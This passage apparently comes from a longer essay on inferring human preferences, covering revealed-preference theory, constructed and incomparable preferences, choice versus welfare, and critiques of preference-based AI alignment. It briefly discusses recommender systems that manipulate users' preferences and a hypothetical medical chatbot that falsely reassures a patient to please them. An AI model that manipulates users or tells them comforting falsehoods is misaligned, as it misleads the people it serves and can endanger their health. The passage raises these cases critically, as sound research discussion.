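Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and colleagues studied this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They trained a model on past interactions to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then penalised recommenders whose predicted changes differed too much from changes considered safe, such as those that would happen without the system. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. On a real platform, however, nobody observes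 how the same person's tastes would have developed without recommendations, and the designer has to decide which changes count as safe.

Recommendations can also alter the data without changing anyone's tastes. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so an engagement algorithm gradually changes the chronological feed too. Their audit used that feed as a record of what people had deliberately chosen to follow, but the algorithm had probably influenced some of those choices. Uğurel and Yabe describe a simulation in which recommendations made each person's outings more varied but concentrated visits on popular places. A system that then used popularity as evidence of quality would partly be measuring the effect of its own earlier recommendations.

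Field evidence of lasting change is mixed. In another part of their experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, and these people continued to use it less after the payments stopped. Present use therefore depends partly on past use, but this doesn't show that any particular ranking changed what people like. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that changing the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on hostility between political sides over up to three months. Their experiment could not detect changes caused by people learning to write the kinds of posts an algorithm promotes, since those posts also appear in the feeds of people who don't use the algorithm.

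## Arguments about what a fitted utility stands for

When people's clicks and survey answers conflict, more data cannot settle which is the preference, because that depends on what a preference is. Some economists think a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so a utility function that fits the choices has captured it completely. Most philosophers who write about the question think a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choices, so a function that fits them well may still misrepresent it. Philosophical arguments can show, often with a single example, that a conclusion does not follow from someone's choices, but not how many people resemble the example.

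### Preference as a pattern of choice

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviourism and the second mentalism. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that philosophers typically regard utilities as psychologically real, whereas behaviourists regard them as mere representations of preferences. Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, but his successors developed methods for constructing utility functions from choices, such as Afriat's. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, points out that mentalists can use these methods too, if they treat the result as an estimate and look for other evidence.

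Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) defend a stricter position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. On Dietrich and List's reading, they hold that economists should test theories only against choices, and that theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Suppose one economist thinks people buy organic food for their health, and another thinks they buy it to impress the neighbours. If both predict the same purchases in every situation, Gul and Pesendorfer would count the two explanations as the same theory.

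Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and physicists accepted electrons though they could observe only their effects. The evidence a science can use also grows, so economists have no reason to rule out interviews or brain recordings permanently. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because no general choice procedure can reveal everything in the theory. In a game, for example, a player's move depends on how they rank outcomes that only their opponent can choose between.

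These replies justify studying states of mind in economics, but they don't show that any particular utility function describes one. Physicists believe in electrons because many different kinds of experiment give consistent evidence for them. A utility function that predicts only the kind of choice it was fitted to has much weaker support.

In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends behaviourism without denying that people have beliefs and desires. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and researchers have applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. If a utility function only describes choices, it can apply to all these people and animals, whatever mental processes produce their choices.

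Thoma's main argument is about how detailed the options have to be. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she wants to stay calm for a meeting. No single ranking of coffee and tea fits both days, so an analyst has to rank more specific options, such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". But on the first morning the woman just wanted coffee and wasn't thinking about meetings. Thoma concludes that the detailed ranking describes the woman's choices rather than her thoughts.

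Beck replies that a preference need not be conscious. Something in the woman leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, and it exists on both mornings even if only part of it is active. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends that economists fit a ranking to the choices first and then ask which states of mind best explain it. A mentalist could accept this advice, since it doesn't assume that the explanation will look like the ranking.

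### Romeo's mistake

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. He argues that choices cannot reveal such a ranking by themselves, because they also depend on beliefs. Romeo, for instance, takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is asleep, so he is in fact choosing death over a life with her. If preferences were simply choices, Romeo would prefer death to a life with Juliet.

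Beck discusses a case from Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. An analyst who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions.

A behaviourist can reply by describing the options as Romeo saw them. On that description, Romeo prefers death to a life without Juliet, which is correct. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that this requires a limited mentalism about the options, but maintains that the preference itself is a pattern of choice. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to be consistent with what the person believes and to include any perceived feature that would change the choice. The description of Romeo's options therefore includes Juliet's supposed death but omits the colour of the bottle.

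The reply makes the theory harder to test. Romeo's action fits a man who thinks Juliet is dead and cannot bear to live without her, but it also fits one who knows she is alive and wants to escape her. An analyst who can invent beliefs freely can explain anything, even cyclic choices, by supposing that the person expected a hidden prize with each option they picked. To rule this out, the analyst needs separate evidence of what Romeo believed, such as whether the letter explaining Juliet's plan reached him. Choices alone are then not enough, so Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction on evidence fails even if Thoma is right about what a preference is.

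Beck also objects to Thoma's second condition. A feature changes someone's choice because the person cares about it, so an analyst who lists such features is already collecting facts about motives. A behaviourist could answer that an experimenter can vary a feature and watch what happens, without any theory of motives. This works for choices that can be repeated, such as between coffee and tea, but not for one that can't, such as Romeo's decision to take poison. Where experiments are impossible, the analyst has to guess what the person cares about.

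### Whether preferences cause choices

Behaviourists also have trouble explaining choices. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. On a unificationist account, a ranking can explain many separate choices by showing that they all follow one pattern.

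Beck thinks this still leaves out the cause. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over the same toss for tea. If we jog her arm so that she takes the tea, she will presumably still choose the toss for coffee. If we change her tastes, both choices will change. The first choice therefore does not cause the second, and both have a common cause, which mentalists call her preference.

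This is a good argument for a common cause, but not for one that resembles a utility function. In Collins's experiments, for example, a short-lived memory and a habit unaffected by success together produced behaviour that looked like the result of a single process of learning from reward.

The causes of a choice matter most when circumstances change. In an example by Francesco Guala that Beck discusses, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. If the neighbours start giving, Tony will probably join in and Vince won't. A behaviourist can describe this as a difference in hypothetical choices, but their actual choices so far are identical. Tony's regret is evidence of the difference before any neighbour gives.

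Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. That may be true for someone who forecasts coffee sales, but someone who wants to help people get what they prefer does need one. A helper who went only by choices would give Romeo the poison, even though he chooses it only because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead.

### The last apple

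Some choices depend on the menu for a good reason. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or have nothing, and she takes nothing out of politeness. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Adding an apple changes her choice between the first apple and nothing.

Suppose that guests like her take the last apple 10% of the time. The Boltzmann rule then predicts that 18% will take an apple when there are two equally good ones. If 80% actually do, each apple's share has risen from 10% to 40%. No random utility model allows an added option to raise the share of an existing one. The decoy beer violated the same condition, so a consistency test cannot distinguish the guest's deliberate politeness from what looks like a failure of reasoning in the beer case.

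An analyst can make the guest's choices consistent by distinguishing between taking the last apple and taking an apple when another remains. If taking the last apple has a utility of −1, taking nothing has 0 and taking an apple that leaves another has 1, she maximises utility on both menus. Unlike assigning a separate utility to every menu, this redescription makes a prediction. If manners are the reason, she should also leave the last pear, but take the last apple when she is alone.

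The guest's choice also shows that someone may rank two actions without ranking the objects involved in the same way. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) makes the same point about politics. Someone who joins a riot against the government trivially prefers rioting to not rioting, but may not want a change of government. They may have joined because they fear what will happen to people who stay out.

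Sen's 1977 essay *Rational Fools* argues that people do not always choose out of self-interest. If the thought of someone being tortured makes us ill, we may try to stop the torture partly for our own relief, a motive Sen calls sympathy. If it does not make us feel worse off but we act because we think it is wrong, he calls the motive commitment. People who act from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for them.

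Hausman's preference rankings cover everything the person considers relevant, so they can include commitments. This keeps the link between preference and choice, but satisfying a preference may then not benefit the person who has it. Suppose Maria votes for a tax that will cost her £500 and pay for someone else's medicine. A utility function fitted to her vote ranks the tax above no tax. If an economist treats that ranking as a gain to Maria and adds it to the patient's gain, the economist counts the medicine twice and leaves out Maria's £500.

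### Preferences that people construct

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than having them beforehand as assumed so far, and that the question affects the result. The gamblers who choose one bet but put a higher price on the other are one example. If he is right, they had no true ranking of the bets before they answered, so neither answer is a distorted measure of one.

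In a study published in 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, one with 500 deaths a year at a cost of $55 million and the other with 570 deaths at $12 million. About two-thirds chose the safer programme, accepting an extra $43 million for 70 fewer deaths, or about $614,000 for each death prevented. The researchers showed other people the same programmes with one number missing and asked them to fill in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Only about 4% of these answers implied that people would pay that much to prevent a death.

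As with the gambles, utilities fitted to people's choices will contradict utilities fitted to the numbers they give when matching. In Slovic's interpretation, people who choose look for a reason, and saving lives is a better reason than saving money. People who match numbers have to trade lives against money.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that people derive their preferences from reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. They suggest that AI systems learn the concepts people use to evaluate options, such as kindness or fairness, and how people combine them. Such a system could learn that someone cares about both deaths and cost, and that the balance between them depends on the question asked, but it would still need a way to choose which balance to use.

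A utility function can still be useful if people construct their preferences when they choose. Someone who constructs them from stable values, in the same way each time, may choose as consistently as someone with a ranking already in their head. The function will then predict further choices of the same kind.

### Careers that nobody can rank

Sometimes people think hard about two options and still cannot rank them. The completeness axiom treats every such case as indifference. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used the small-improvement argument to show that this can be wrong:

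1. Leila does not prefer a career in music to one in medicine, or the other way round.
2. She prefers the music career with an extra £500 a year to the same career without it.
3. She still does not prefer the better-paid music career to medicine.
4. If she found music and medicine equally good, the extra £500 would make music better. She therefore does not find them equally good.

The Boltzmann rule cannot represent Leila's choices. Suppose she picks a music career and a medical career equally often, but picks a better-paid music career over the first one 99% of the time. The rule then assigns the first music career and the medical career equal utility, so it wrongly predicts that she will also pick the better-paid music career over the medical career 99% of the time.

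One reply is that Leila doesn't know which career is better for her. Suppose her estimate of the difference in value between music and medicine is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 20 units, and the raise is worth 1 unit. After the raise, she should think it only 52% likely that music is better. Her uncertainty about what a musician's life is like cancels out when she compares the two music careers, so she can easily tell that the better-paid one is better. Thurstone's full equation, which allows impressions to rise and fall together, can therefore predict her choices without assuming that any options are incomparable.

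Ignorance does not justify Leila's indecision, however. If the difference averages zero before the raise, it averages 1 unit afterwards, and someone who maximises expected utility should take the music career without hesitation. Her indecision is reasonable only if she cannot say what the average is either. Chang also applies the argument to someone who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. They know how both taste to them, so it is hard to say what they could be ignorant of.

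Other defenders of a complete ranking say that the options are nearly equal and that people do not notice small differences. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. But Leila notices the £500 immediately when she compares the two music careers. Her case fits this account only if the threshold for noticing a difference is higher when the options are unlike each other. This is plausible, and choices alone may not distinguish a high threshold from true incomparability. It would help to let people answer "I can't say", to repeat the question after they have learned more, and to find out how large a raise would change their minds.

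Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose representing such preferences with several utilities or with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose music scores 8 for creativity and 3 for security, medicine scores 4 and 8, and Leila's weight on creativity could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Career | Value if creativity has a weight of 0.4 | Value if creativity has a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5.0 | 6.5 |
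| Music with a raise (security 3.5) | 5.3 | 6.65 |
| Medicine | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The better-paid music career ranks above the other music career at both weights, but whether either ranks above medicine depends on the weight. An assistant that used this model could recommend the better-paid music career over the other and leave the choice between music and medicine to Leila.

A traditional objection is that people with gaps in their rankings can be exploited. Leila might swap the better-paid music career for medicine, then swap medicine for the worse-paid music career, and end up £500 a year poorer. She can avoid this by never accepting an option she considers worse than one she has already given up, though she then has to remember what she has given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore deny that rationality requires a complete ranking.

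### Choice and welfare

Even a complete and consistent ranking may not reflect what is good for someone. Kahneman distinguished decision utility (the weight an outcome has in a choice) from experienced utility (how good or bad it feels at the time). In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1993, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed slightly. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 of 32 chose the longer one.

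The researchers' explanation is that people remember an experience mainly by its worst moment and its end. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then, in the longer trial, falls steadily to 6. The longer trial has more total pain (690 units, compared with 480 for the shorter one), but the average of its worst and last moments is 7, compared with 8 for the shorter trial. Decision utility therefore favours the longer trial, even though experienced utility is higher in the shorter one.

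Experienced utility has its own problems as a measure of welfare. Mountaineers spend days cold and frightened, yet many would not swap the climb for a week on a beach. They may care about the achievement or the memory as well as the feelings, and they are not obviously mistaken.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare from choices alone, even when the choices conflict. Under their rule, x is better than y for someone if they never choose y when x is available. Suppose Omar always chooses videos without advertisements over the same videos with them. When choosing at noon, he picks sleep over videos for midnight, but at midnight he watches videos. The rule ranks videos without advertisements above videos with them, but does not rank sleep against videos.

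The rule never produces a cycle. Suppose x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. Someone choosing from all three could not choose any of them, because a better option would always be available. Since they must choose something, the cycle is impossible.

But a single odd choice is enough to leave two options unranked, so the rule may support fewer conclusions as the economist observes more choices. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the economist discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, not because they wanted to be run over. However, the economist needs evidence about what people noticed and believed to identify such mistakes, so the rule no longer relies on choices alone.

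Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that economists who correct choices in this way imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person. In *‘On the Econ within’*, they argue that Hausman implicitly does the same. Someone might take cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is there instead. An economist may ask which one the person would choose if the display had no influence, but there may be no answer if the person just wanted whatever looked nice. The objection is weaker for Romeo and the American pedestrians, whose mistakes are about facts.

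People also have preferences about their own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who is happy to be addicted with one who wants to stop wanting the drug. Both take it whenever they can, so the same utility function fits both, but only the second would welcome help to stop. Still, a preference about preferences need not always take priority. A gay man who grew up among people who condemned homosexuality may wish that he were not attracted to men, but it does not follow that he would be better off without the attraction.

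In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) apply these distinctions to recommender systems. Researchers often justify these systems by saying that they estimate users' preferences and recommend items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic ideas that decades of research have contradicted. The usual justification requires inferring preferences from clicks and welfare from preferences, and platform data establish neither inference.

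### Replacing preferences in AI alignment

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues combine many of these arguments in the most comprehensive critique of preferences from computer science. They reject four assumptions, which they say most AI alignment work shares in part.

| Assumption | Main objection | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function | People reason with limited time and with values that may not fit on one scale | Models of limited reasoning, and of the concepts people use to evaluate options |
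| Rational agents maximise expected utility | Rationality does not require a complete ranking, and the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable | Tools that are consistent only within their task, and systems that reason about which preferences to have |
| An AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and between contexts | Standards for the particular task, or for a good assistant |
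| An AI system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not match what is good for people or acceptable to them | Standards that the people affected agree on, with different ones for different systems |

Their model of limited reasoning assumes that people make good use of the time and attention they have. Someone who checks five of 200 phone contracts and takes the best of the five does not dislike the other 195. The assumption also restricts what the planner can be, and the planner–reward result shows that some such restriction is necessary to infer anything from behaviour.

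The proposal about standards is the more radical one. Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot about a lump and would much prefer to hear that it is harmless. A chatbot that satisfies this preference will reassure them, but a good medical assistant will tell them to see a doctor. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters often already apply a standard. When a company asks raters which answer is less harmful, they judge harm, and it is a mistake to treat that judgement as an overall preference.

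A defender of preferences can reply that the patient also wants to stay alive and, on reflection, would prefer the honest answer. Hausman's definition of preference would include this considered preference. The critique is therefore stronger against preferences expressed at the moment of choosing than against preferences in general. But nobody can read considered preferences directly from clicks, so the reply supports the objection to current methods.

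A more serious difficulty is that developers would also have to learn the standards from people. If they ask raters which of two answers a good assistant would give, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the replies, menu effects and disagreement will still be problems. The question is at least clearer, because raters can check whether an answer is honest against the facts but have nothing to check when they say which answer they like.

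People would also have to agree on the standards, and what they agree to depends on what they want and how much bargaining power they have. Standards can conflict, as honesty and kindness do when someone asks for an opinion of their badly written novel. Developers need some way to resolve these conflicts, and if they give each standard a weight, they have built another utility function.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their work as a critical review and a research programme, not a refutation of the preference-based approach. They still consider learned rewards suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. The delivery game is such a task because a coin makes up for a dollar's worth of driving, but people have not agreed on how many kind answers make up for a dishonest one.
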